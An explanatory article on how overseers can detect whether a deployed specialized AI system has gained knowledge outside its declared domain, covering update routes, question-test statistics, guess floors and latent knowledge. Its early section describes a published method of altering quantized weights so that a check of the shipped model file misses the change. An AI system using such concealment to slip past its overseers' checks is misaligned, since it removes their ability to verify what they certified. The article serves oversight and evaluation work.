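# Detecting Whether a Specialized AI System's Knowledge Has Widened After Deployment

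## What it means for a specialized system's knowledge to widen

A specialized AI system is one that a developer trains and deploys for a stated range of subjects or tasks, called its declared domain, such as reviewing contracts or drafting medical reports. Its limited knowledge outside that domain is sometimes part of the argument for accepting it. A tool with no working knowledge of chemistry or computer security is less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and its testers have fewer kinds of behavior to examine. That argument holds for the version they tested, but many systems keep changing after deployment. An overseer (a regulator, a customer or the developer's own safety staff) then has to find out whether the current version has broader knowledge than the one that passed.

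Current monitoring practice comes close to this question but does not address it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops and a literature review. The closest category is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. A report-drafting tool could learn tax law and still pass this check every month, because the new knowledge would not make its reports worse.

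The example throughout is a hypothetical hospital that uses a language model to draft radiology reports. Radiologists correct the drafts, and each month the supplier retrains the model on the corrections. The elements of this case are ordinary. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial-scale model that drafts reports from X-rays and mammograms, and *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) cites clinical work in which AI drafting cut documentation time by over 15%. US regulation also allows for retraining. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance for AI-enabled medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can file its planned changes with the device application. The National Law Review explains that an approved plan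 can then authorize both the device and its future modifications. The hospital's model could therefore differ from the one in the original application without a new application for each change.

### How a deployed system changes

The most familiar way to widen a system's knowledge is to update its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, for example by retraining it on corrections. Comparing the running file with the certified one can miss such an update, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *In-Cell Learning*. Suppliers often ship a model with each weight rounded to one of sixteen levels, which takes 4 bits of storage per weight. All values in a small interval around a level round to that level. Liu and colleagues train adjustments that keep each weight inside its interval, so the model runs on changed weights, but rounding them again returns the shipped codes exactly. They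 used this method to add 83–99% of a corpus of real facts to published models from two families. The adjustments are stored in a separate file, so a check of the shipped file alone would miss them, but a check of everything the system loads would find them.

A system can also gain knowledge without changes to its weights, through a retrieval store or a memory store. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches, and it copies what it finds into the model's prompt. A memory store works similarly, except that the system writes the entries itself. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a general move in this direction, with updates spreading from a model's parameters to several carriers of knowledge outside the model.

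*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much a memory store helped an agent that handled simulated bank customers. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. After a failed attempt, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote one rule into its memory. With those rules, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the same agent without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. The authors work for The Memory Company and tested the company's own product, using error-free corrections that few workplaces could supply, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. It is still hard to dispute that a system can learn this way while its underlying model stays frozen. The lessons can also leak into other subjects. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For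 Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a program-repair rule that is learned on one family of problems and later enters prompts for other families through a shared memory.

New tools are a third route. If the supplier connects the radiology model to a web search engine, the system can answer questions about almost anything that same day. The last route is a new base model, which the supplier swaps in while keeping the surrounding prompts and stores. All the weights change at once, which may bring in every subject the new model's developer trained it on, and the old memory can keep working. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large a memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than without memory.

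Widening means a gain in usable knowledge of subjects outside the system's declared domain, compared with an earlier version kept for this purpose, called the reference version. The definition covers the whole system, so a fuller document store can widen it even if the model inside is identical. Better knowledge of chest anatomy does not count as widening for the radiology system, because chest anatomy is within its domain.

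### Facts, world models, prompts and skill

A rising test score can reflect growth in stored facts, in a connected world model, in the ability to use information in the prompt, or in general skill, and any one of these can grow without the others.

Stored facts are the simplest. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by ranking. For a question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and let the model score them all:

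K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Two acceptable wordings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten right-wrong pairs, and a model that ranks the right answer higher in eight of them has K = 0.8. A value of 1 means the model ranks the right answer higher in every pair. K does not depend on a single generated answer, which can vary with the phrasing of the question or with chance.

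A world model is connected internal knowledge of how some part of the world works, which supports predictions as well as recall of single facts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a stricter definition based on a network's representation, the vector of internal activations it computes for an input. The representation contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps it onto a simplified state of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, that state might be its position on a floor plan. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input recovers the same state, because otherwise the network has contributed nothing. Under this definition, accurate predictions don't establish that a system has a world model. A lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe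 and still not count as having a model of the game. The criteria cover only the current state, not the effects of actions, so they are narrower in that respect than the everyday idea of understanding how something works.

The usual outward sign that a model's knowledge is connected is that it can answer questions that join facts. Models often do badly on these questions even when they demonstrably know each fact. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and kept a chain only if the model could answer each link separately. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, three large open models correctly answered 37–64% of two-link questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more links. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt, under invented names so that memory could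 not help, the same models answered every two-link question correctly. Joining facts given in the prompt is clearly a separate ability from joining facts from memory, and the models are strong at it.

Facts learned through retraining can be even less connected to a model's other knowledge than facts from its original training. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models altered facts, for example that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that built on them, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. They answered about half of comparable questions built on their original knowledge. Shi traced the failure to where the new fact is stored. The second step of the question draws on the country as represented in the model's middle layers,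 where the representation still resembled the old country. When Shi replaced it with the representation the model forms when it reads the word "Japan", one model's accuracy on questions phrased as sentences to complete rose from 21–28% to about 55%. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that retraining stores facts in places that support direct recall but do not feed the layers where multi-step reasoning happens.

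This result does not hold in every study. Liu and colleagues report that facts they had added from separate sentences did combine, at roughly twice the rate of the model's older facts. Shi overwrote facts the models had already learned, while Liu and colleagues added facts that were mostly missing, which may account for part of the difference. A system that can write out its intermediate steps can also use them to combine facts, an option that both Shi and Detkov and colleagues deliberately ruled out. For an overseer, recall of a new fact is therefore weak evidence of a new world model, and failure on a question that requires combining facts is weak evidence that the facts are missing.

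The radiology example shows how the four come apart.

- **Stored facts.** Suppose the corrections mention which town each referring clinic is in. The model may learn to name the towns and still be unable to say which of two clinics lies nearer the coast.
- **World model.** Suppose it held the towns and the roads between them from the start. Further training might lead it to combine them and predict travel times, with no new fact stored.
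- **Use of the prompt.** The model might get better at answering questions about a long referral letter, including the passage on insurance. Without the letter it would know no more insurance law than before.
- **General skill.** The model might learn to follow instructions more exactly, so that it stops giving two answers to multiple-choice questions. Its geography score would rise with no geography learned.

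### Breadth as a profile

Breadth is best described as a list of subjects with a measured level of knowledge for each. A system's knowledge has widened if its level rises in any subject outside its declared domain. An average across subjects can hide such a rise. If testers track twenty subjects and a radiology model gains 30 points in pharmacology alone, its average rises by 1.5 points. If it also loses 30 points in European history over the same months, its average does not change.

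Real updates are this uneven. After a full cycle of updates in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, scores on three of four general test suites had fallen by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on the fourth had fallen by 13.7. A test's mix of questions can mislead in the same way. On one of Shi's models, ordinary retraining scored 71% on a standard multi-step test but 30% on the questions that required the new fact as an intermediate step. The standard score was high because 241 of the test's 300 two-step questions ended in the answer the training had taught.

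A profile can show gains only in the subjects that someone chose to list, and a broad heading such as "medicine" can hide a gain in one branch of medicine.

### Systems that were never narrow inside

Most real radiology models know something about subjects outside radiology. The developers of Harrison.Rad 1.5 started with a base language model and adapted it to radiology reports, then trained it further on about six million image-report instances and on clinical conversations. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a lighter form of specialization, in which a prompt tells an open-weights language model to "act as an experienced radiologist" and comment on a report. Such a prompt doesn't change what the model knows about other subjects.

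Such a system is likely to have much latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model holds but does not show under the test being used. Gekhman and colleagues found some even in models that nobody had tried to narrow. They scored answers using the probabilities that a model gives to the words, then using a small classifier that reads its internal activations. Across three open models, the classifier revealed 40% more knowledge on average than the probabilities did, ranging from 14% more in one model to 57% more in another. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

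How much of a model's latent knowledge a test reveals depends on elicitation, which is whatever a tester does to draw that knowledge out, from rewording a prompt to further training. A gain in test results may therefore not mean that the model has learned anything new. Suppose the supplier's first version declines questions outside radiology, and later retraining removes that habit. The new version starts answering history questions using knowledge the first version already had. An overseer may well care, since the system now behaves differently for users, but the model has not learned any history. Testers can distinguish this case from new learning by applying the same elicitation effort to the reference version. If that version also gives the history answers, the system's knowledge has not widened.

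### Errors, limits and access

A test for widening can raise a false alarm, indicating new knowledge where there is none, or miss, indicating no change when the system has learned something. Better instruction-following, for example, can cause a false alarm by raising a geography score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms, false positive and false negative, for the same errors in tests of dangerous abilities. Testing more subjects leads to more false alarms. If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and testers apply it to twenty subjects in which the system's knowledge has not changed, they should expect one false alarm on average.

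Misses depend heavily on the detection limit, the smallest gain in knowledge that testers can distinguish from noise. Suppose testers put 100 geography questions to each version and the reference version gets 30 right. With independent sampling, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a gain must reach roughly 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 questions, the limit falls to about 4 points. Training also adds noise. Liu and colleagues trained a model twice with identical settings, and recall differed by 6.4 points between the two runs. A gap of that size between two versions may therefore be real without being caused by the content of the new data.

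A positive control is a test item whose answer the testers are already sure the model knows. If the model fails it, the test cannot detect knowledge of that kind, and a negative result on other such items is uninformative. Detkov and colleagues used positive controls when they checked that the model knew each single fact before testing a chain of them. For the radiology model, the control has to lie outside the declared domain. A question about the lungs would show that the model is running and understands the format, but the model might answer it while declining every question about history. The testers could instead, for instance, train a fact from outside radiology into a copy of the model and use that as the control.

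The tests an evaluator can run depend on their access to the model, which this section divides into three levels. With text output alone, evaluators can ask questions and read the answers. With token probabilities, they can also see the probability the model assigned to each word or piece of a word, so they can notice when the right answer was a close second, or measure how well the model predicts a passage on an unfamiliar subject. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal representations, retrain copies and compare the internals of different versions. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls the first level black-box access and the second gray-box access. Charnock and colleagues define gray-box access differently, including some access to activations and some retraining, so two evaluators who both report gray-box access may have had quite different access. Developers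 have reasons to withhold even token probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

An overseer has to ask separately for the documents, memories and tools around the model, because none of the three levels covers them. The overseer also needs the same access to the reference version as to the current one. A hospital that buys report drafting as an online service will often see only text. It can compare versions only if the supplier still runs the old one or someone at the hospital kept the old version's answers.

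## Repeated question tests outside the declared domain

The simplest way to look for widening is to ask the reference version a fixed set of questions on subjects outside the declared domain, ask every later version the same questions, and look for answers that have become correct. The method needs only text output, so even a customer of an online service can use it if someone ran the questions before the first update.

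For the radiology system, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Choose the subjects, say twenty of them from tax law to geography, and write 400 questions on each.
2. Fix everything else that can affect a score, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the order of the answer options, the length limit on answers and the scoring rule.
3. Run the set on the reference version twice, to learn how many answers change when the system has learned nothing.
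4. Run it on each update under the same settings, and record for every question whether the answer went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong or stayed as it was.

The item-by-item record in the last step matters because many answers can change while the total score barely moves. In one experiment in *SCIENCEMETER* (2025), a study of how language models take in new research, an update changed 30.4% of a model's answers about older papers from wrong to right and 26.1% from right to wrong, so its total score rose by only about 4 points.

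### Unknown, wrong and correct

*SCIENCEMETER* also offers a finer way to sort answers. Its dataset covers ten fields and groups papers on the same topic in threes: one from before the model's cutoff (the date its training text ends), one from after it, and a still later one that stands in for future research. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim the paper supports and one it doesn't. In the easier of two tasks, the model being tested judges whether a claim holds.

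A judgment counts as correct or incorrect only if the model is confident in it, and otherwise the claim counts as unknown. Three checks vote on confidence: whether the model answers that it needs more information, whether it gives the same answer to three rewordings, and whether GPT-4o finds its wording confident. The measure closest to widening is knowledge acquisition:

acquisition = (claims that move from unknown to correct) ÷ (claims that were unknown before the update)

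In computer science, the best update method acquired 71.7% of new claims on average. The best score on claims from the "future" papers, which no update had included, was 37.7%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the share of claims that became confidently wrong. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on new papers and then on questions and answers, 38.9% of the unknown claims became correct, 28.3% became confidently wrong and 32.8% stayed unknown. A claim has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. If the wrong verdicts were guesses, about as many of the right ones probably were too, which leaves roughly 11% of the claims learned. On the future claims, 24.1% became correct and 41.3% stayed unknown, so the remaining 34.6% became confidently wrong. Training seems to have increased the model's confidence on those claims without increasing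 its knowledge. An overseer who counted only moves from unknown to correct would have recorded a gain in knowledge in both cases.

### Six models trained on newer text

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, studied models that more closely resemble a deployed system that keeps learning. They trained six open models from three families, each on about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text from after its training cutoff, then tested them on true/false and four-option questions drawn from daily news. Their main score, macro-F1, averages a model's separate scores for each possible answer, so a model that always answers "true" does badly.

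On news from after the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09 and Gemma 3 1B gained 0.07, while the three Llama models ranged from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.04. When the researchers retrained two models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes are close to noise. Öncel and colleagues suggest that models with less original training text per parameter could learn more, but the pattern has one clear exception and isn't statistically significant across six models. Whatever the cause, a list of what went into an update is a poor guide to how much the model learned from it.

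Some of the gain was probably not knowledge of the news at all. On the true/false questions, Gemma's macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only 4 percentage points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from no longer favoring one answer. A second experiment is more telling. The researchers updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each on text from a successive half-year, and tested it on every period after every round:

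| Questions about | Before training | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

Over 70% of the gain on the 2025 questions came in the first round, before the model had trained on any text from 2025. The early text may have supplied useful background, or the model may have become better at this kind of question.

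Five of the six models also improved on questions drawn from pages published after all the training text, by amounts similar to their gains on the main test. This is good evidence, as Öncel and colleagues argue, that the models had not just memorized articles. It also shows overseers that scores can rise on questions about events the model has never read about. A test set should therefore include some questions whose answers no version could have learned. If the score on those questions rises by 3 points and the score on geography by 4, only the 1-point difference is evidence of new geographical knowledge.

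### Guess floors

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing would produce. Before adding facts to their models, Liu and colleagues calculated a guess floor for each of the eight subjects covered by their 507 questions. This is the score expected from picking at random among the answers that occur in a subject, and it ranged from 0.3% for newly approved drugs to 50% for a pair of news items.

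The Formula One questions show why the guessing floor matters. The original model named the right winner in 6 of 28 races, or 21.4%, while it scored zero in most other subjects. This is weak evidence that it knew anything about motor racing, because only five drivers had won those races and picking among them at random would score 20% on average. Naming the most frequent winner every time would score at least 21.4%, since with five winners across 28 races, at least one driver must have won six or more. After training on the facts, the model scored 100%, which guessing could not realistically reach.

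*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), a reanalysis of a set of financial tests, turns this into a rule. Its floor is the score from always giving the most common answer. A result clears the floor only if its whole confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is above the floor. The Formula One score of six right out of 28 has an interval from about 10% to 40%, so it would count as a tie. Of 192 combinations of model, settings and task, 15 cleared the floor, 24 tied and 153 fell below it.

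### Small gains and paired answers

Guessing also makes small gains hard to see. Suppose the reference version of the radiology model knows nothing about a subject, and an update teaches it the answers to 5% of the 400 questions. Each question has four options. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a convenient model of this situation, in which a system knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest:

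expected accuracy = K + (1 − K) ÷ 4

With K = 0 the expected accuracy is 25%, and with K = 0.05 it is 28.75%. The standard error of a single run is about 2.2 percentage points, so this 3.75-point gain is only 1.7 standard errors. The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard error of about 3.1 points, so testers comparing two runs at the usual 95% confidence level would detect the gain only about 22% of the time.

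They can do much better by comparing answers question by question. The standard tool is McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the two versions did equally well. If f questions went from wrong to right, b went from right to wrong, and the set has N questions, then:

change in accuracy = (f − b) ÷ N

The appendix to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a small case with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 items, a gain of 35 percentage points. The test uses only the nine items that changed. A fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, about 4% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether an optimized model has lost accuracy. An overseer who cares only about gains could run the one-sided test in the other direction, which would be more sensitive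 to gains than the two-sided test.

How much pairing helps depends on how the model responds to the 380 questions it still can't answer. The reference version would have guessed about 5 of the 20 newly learned answers correctly, so learning alone changes about 15 answers from wrong to right. The table shows three possibilities and, for each, the probability of a split at least as uneven between answers that became right and answers that became wrong if the update had taught the model nothing.

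| Behavior on questions it doesn't know | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every old guess | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Changes a few guesses | 23 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Guesses afresh every time | 86 | 71 | 0.26 |

In the top row, pairing leaves no reasonable doubt about a gain that was barely detectable in the totals, but in the bottom row it doesn't make the gain any clearer. Testers can get closer to the top row's conditions by turning off random sampling, if the supplier allows it.

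In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, an update changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to four-option questions about events after its cutoff, turning 5.2% from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong. The item counts for this model match the paper's accuracy scores, which is not true of all six models. With 4,863 questions, pairing each question's answers before and after the update cuts the standard error of the difference from about 1.0 point to about 0.4, so the 3.1-point gain stands out clearly.

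### Twenty subjects, every month

Testing many subjects brings back the problem of false alarms. If testers check twenty independent subjects at the 5% level and the system has learned nothing, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they repeat the tests every month for a year, they run 240 tests and should expect twelve false alarms.

The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty subjects each test must pass at 0.25%. The top row of the table above would still count as a gain, but the middle row would not, because the correction makes the tests less sensitive. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, 15 of 19 significant paired results remained significant after a correction for 24 comparisons, and 4 became ties. For a full year of monthly tests on all twenty subjects, the threshold would fall to about 0.02%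 per test. The top row would meet even that, but if the model also changed a few of its old guesses, testers would need a larger gain or more questions.

A second set of questions is often a better use of effort. Testers can test all twenty subjects at the 5% level, then retest any subject that raises an alarm at the same level, using new questions on both versions. A subject with no real change raises an alarm in both tests 0.25% of the time, the same rate as under the correction, and only subjects that raised an alarm in the first test need extra questions.

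Retesting with new questions removes bad luck in the choice of questions but not errors that recur. If an update makes the radiology model better at picking a single option, its score will rise on the new questions too. It will probably also rise in most of the twenty subjects at once, so the subjects' results are not independent. A jump in pharmacology alone is better evidence of new knowledge than a similar rise everywhere, although a new base model could add knowledge of all twenty subjects at once.

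### Leaked questions and help from the prompt

The longer testers use a question set, the more likely it is to end up in the training data. The radiology supplier may log every prompt the hospital sends, including the test questions, and someone may correct the answers along with the month's reports. The next version could then answer those 400 questions without knowing anything else about the subject. Public question sets can also enter the training data through ordinary web text.

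An overseer can guard against leaked questions by holding back part of the question set and using it only when scores rise. If the gain appears on the old questions but not on the unused ones, a leak is the likely explanation. If the supplier shares the training data, the overseer can also search it for the test questions. Liu and colleagues searched their training data for sentences that began with the exact wording of a test question and found 52. Those questions would have tested whether the model could complete a sentence from its training and made some subjects look easier to teach than others.

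Leaks also affect the reference version's knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove later material, but the model's knowledge still includes some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An overseer who relied on the stated cutoff instead of testing the reference version could mistakenly attribute this knowledge to an update.

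The same model shows how a system can pass a test using only what is in the prompt. Levine and colleagues tested talkie and smaller models like it on programming in Python, a language created decades after their training text. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models solved some of the problems, but only with simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

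That is an impressive inference, but it isn't evidence that the training text contained any Python. The scoring rule also makes a weak ability look stronger, because a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Even when both versions get the same prompt, the updated one may score higher because it has become better at learning from examples. Levine and colleagues found that their historical models got slowly better at the Python test as they grew larger, with no modern code in their training.

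Testers can check for this by repeating the questions with no examples in the prompt. The main test should leave retrieval and memory stores connected, because widening covers the whole system. If the supplier allows it, a second run with the stores disconnected shows whether the new knowledge is in the model or in the stores.

### Shallow gains

A system can pass all these checks and still have learned very little. In *SearchInstruct*, Barati, Amiri and Faili (2025) updated the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on recent political events. They collected its answers to questions, retrieved current documents, and had a second model correct only the outdated parts of each answer. They then trained Gemma to prefer the corrected answers to its own. Human reviewers confirmed that the updated model answered new questions about the same events correctly.

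In some cases, though, the model had the new fact but almost no related information. It correctly named Masoud Pezeshkian as president of Iran but could not accurately describe his earlier posts or political background. The training data did not cover his career, and the original model lacked that information too. Barati and colleagues do not report how often this happened. A single question about the presidency would have detected a real gain in current-affairs knowledge, but it would not have shown an understanding of Iranian politics.

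The study also shows that a broad test can miss such an update. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering dozens of subjects, the model's average score fell from 68.9% to 66.9%, with losses in all four subject groups.

Testers can measure depth of knowledge by writing questions in clusters. A cluster about a head of state might ask for the person's name, earlier posts and party, and then for an answer that combines two of these. If an update improves only the answers to the first question in each cluster, the model has probably learned a list of names. Improvement across whole clusters is much better evidence of broader knowledge, provided testers have kept the questions out of the training data.

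### What an unchanged score rules out

An unchanged score is informative only if the test could have detected knowledge of that subject. Liu and colleagues checked this with positive controls on the same subject. Their original model answered none of 324 questions about drugs approved from 2024 to 2026, but 53% of similar questions about household drugs such as Tylenol. The question format evidently worked for drugs, so the model probably didn't know the new ones.

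The model knew famous facts and missed obscure ones, regardless of their date. The researchers had first assumed that it failed on recent facts because they came after its cutoff, but it also failed control questions about older rocket launches and older winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics. A control should therefore be about as obscure as the questions it supports. A model that can name the capital of France may still fail a test of minor rivers for reasons unrelated to the test's format.

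With suitable controls, testers can quantify a negative result. Suppose the reference version gets 300 geography questions wrong and the update gets the same 300 wrong. A standard rule of thumb for zero events in n trials puts the upper 95% limit at 3 ÷ n, so the update probably taught the model to answer no more than about 1% of the questions of this kind that it used to miss. This limit covers only the answers the model gives under the test's settings, not everything it has stored. Liu and colleagues' trained model at first scored zero on lottery draws it had memorized, because a length limit cut off its answers.

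## Why a wrong answer does not show that knowledge is absent

When a model answers a question wrongly, the natural conclusion is that it doesn't know the answer. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The scorer saw the model's whole answer and marked it correctly.
- The prompt would have drawn out the answer if the model had it.
- The answers that the tester collected are a fair sample of what the model can produce.
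- Nothing in the model's training or instructions discourages it from giving the answer.

All four can fail while the knowledge is intact, and in one published experiment a failure turned a perfect score into zero.

### Answers that the scorer never saw in full

In that experiment, Liu and colleagues trained their model on the results of 99 draws of Powerball, a US lottery. Each draw is one of about 292 million equally likely combinations, so nothing the model knew about the world could help it guess. The model scored 0 out of 99. Liu and colleagues were ready to report that arbitrary facts are much harder to teach than meaningful ones.

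The wrong answers were caused by the length limit, which stopped every answer at 16 tokens. The model had written "Powerball 1" where the right answer ended in "Powerball 11", and the scoring rule counted incomplete answers as wrong. When the researchers based the limit on the longest answer in the set, the model got all 99 draws right.

A positive control with a short answer would not have exposed the problem, because the name of a drug can fit within 16 tokens. Controls therefore need answers as long as the longest ones in the test. Reading a few wrong answers takes even less effort, and a near miss like "Powerball 1" is easy to spot. If an update leads the radiology model to explain its reasoning before it answers, a fixed length limit may also cut off answers that the reference version gave within the limit, which would lower the score even though the model had lost no knowledge.

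### Prompts that do not draw the answer out

Whether a system uses what it has stored can depend on how a question is worded. Liu and colleagues tested GRACE, which stores each new answer alongside the model, under the prompt that should trigger it. When they stored every test question word for word, the system answered 91.1% of them correctly. But it never used a stored answer for a prompt that had not been stored, so an overseer who asked about the same facts in different words could have found no sign of them.

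A system can also answer wrongly because of text it adds to its own prompt. In another test, Liu and colleagues taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model 2,000 obscure facts, and it answered 81.7% of questions about them from memory. When a search tool added one passage from a large document store, the score fell to 78.5%. The tool found the right passage for only 64% of the questions, and a wrong passage sometimes caused the model to miss a question it could answer from memory. Disconnecting a retrieval store removes a source of help, but it can therefore also reveal knowledge the model already has.

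Instruction tuning, which means training a model on examples of requests and suitable responses, can have a far larger effect. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and on their own TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Each question described a historical event and asked whether the model knew of it, what it was and when it happened. A strict scoring rule required the right year and some correct information beyond the description, while a relaxed rule required only the extra information.

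| Model | Strict recall | Relaxed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before tuning | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Talkie, after tuning | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, before tuning | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 1,000 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 288,000 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |

These figures cover only events from before each model's cutoff, 719 for talkie and 576 for TypewriterLM. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, graded the answers. The researchers kept only events that Gemini could describe and date itself, so the set favors well-known events.

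### How much of talkie's gain was access

After tuning, talkie met the strict standard for about 227 more events, some of which the tuning may have taught it. Luo and colleagues note that talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI model, which could have passed on facts. If that model had passed on much history, talkie should also have learned about events after 1930, yet it still recalled almost none of them. Even so, any older texts in the tuning data could have taught talkie earlier history without revealing anything later.

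TypewriterLM offers a cleaner comparison, because Luo and colleagues limited its tuning responses to words from historical source passages, plus common function words. Tuning on about 1,000 examples raised relaxed recall from about 35 events to 118. So few general examples are unlikely to have covered 83 of the tested events. Tuning on nearly 300 times as many examples did not raise relaxed recall further, as it probably would have if the examples were supplying the facts. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better access to knowledge the model already had. Strict recall rose by about 15 events with the larger set, so the model may have learned a few dates from it, but a difference that small is close to noise.

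Better access can therefore explain a rise of about 14 percentage points in relaxed recall in one model. Talkie's relaxed recall rose by 44.5 points. Talkie is larger and was trained on more text, so it may have had more knowledge to reveal, but the results don't show how much of its gain was new learning. Testers could help separate new learning from better access by searching talkie's tuning data for the events it newly recalled, and by checking whether the untuned model already gave the right year a higher probability than neighboring years.

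If none of the gain came from new learning, the same test revealed at most about one in twelve of the events that the untuned model knew.

### One answer or a thousand

Testers often collect a single answer to each question, which can miss correct answers the model would give on other tries. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. When each model gave one answer per question, choosing the most probable token at every step, the models were right 21.2% of the time on average. When the researchers instead drew 1,000 random answers per question, at least one was correct for 44.3% of the questions.

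Neither the single-answer score nor the thousand-attempt score measures knowledge well. A single answer misses facts that the model could have produced on another attempt, while a thousand attempts will include some lucky guesses. Taking the most common of the thousand answers makes a lucky guess less likely to count, but this scored only 22.0%. More sampling also can't recover an answer that the model practically never produces, even when the researchers' classifier, which reads the model's internal activations, ranks that answer first.

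In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability near zero and never appeared in the 1,000 attempts. But when asked whether a candidate answer was correct, the model gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% probability of being true, tied with "BMW Group". The classifier ranked both correct names above all four wrong ones. On the ranking measure K, the model's knowledge of this fact was 0.375 by the probability of producing each answer, 0.625 by its judgments of candidates, and 1 by the classifier.

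Part of the classifier's success may come from a shortcut. A classifier that had only learned to prefer answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked the two Volvo names highest. But that shortcut would help much less with questions about someone's spouse, and the classifier found more knowledge than the other methods for all four kinds of question in all three models. The shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

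A tester who can see token probabilities can use part of this method without access to the model's internals. In every combination of model and question type, asking the model to judge candidate answers ranked them better than using the probability that the model would produce them. Asking the model to write its confidence as a number worked poorly in early trials, so a tester who sees only text gets much less from this approach.

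### When "I don't know" is only a habit

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's own admissions of ignorance help separate missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. They trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, without instruction tuning, and gave it 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 that attached an invented action to a real event. For each, they measured perplexity, which expresses the model's average uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens. Mean perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. The full descriptions of the real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model was probably not just repeating memorized sentences.

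The model's text did not reflect the difference. After a prompt in which the explorer Zhang Qian had brought the art of flight back from India, the model continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was copying a polite convention from its training texts, in which officials often profess ignorance before answering in detail. During training, the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew, but the rate of such phrases moved between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

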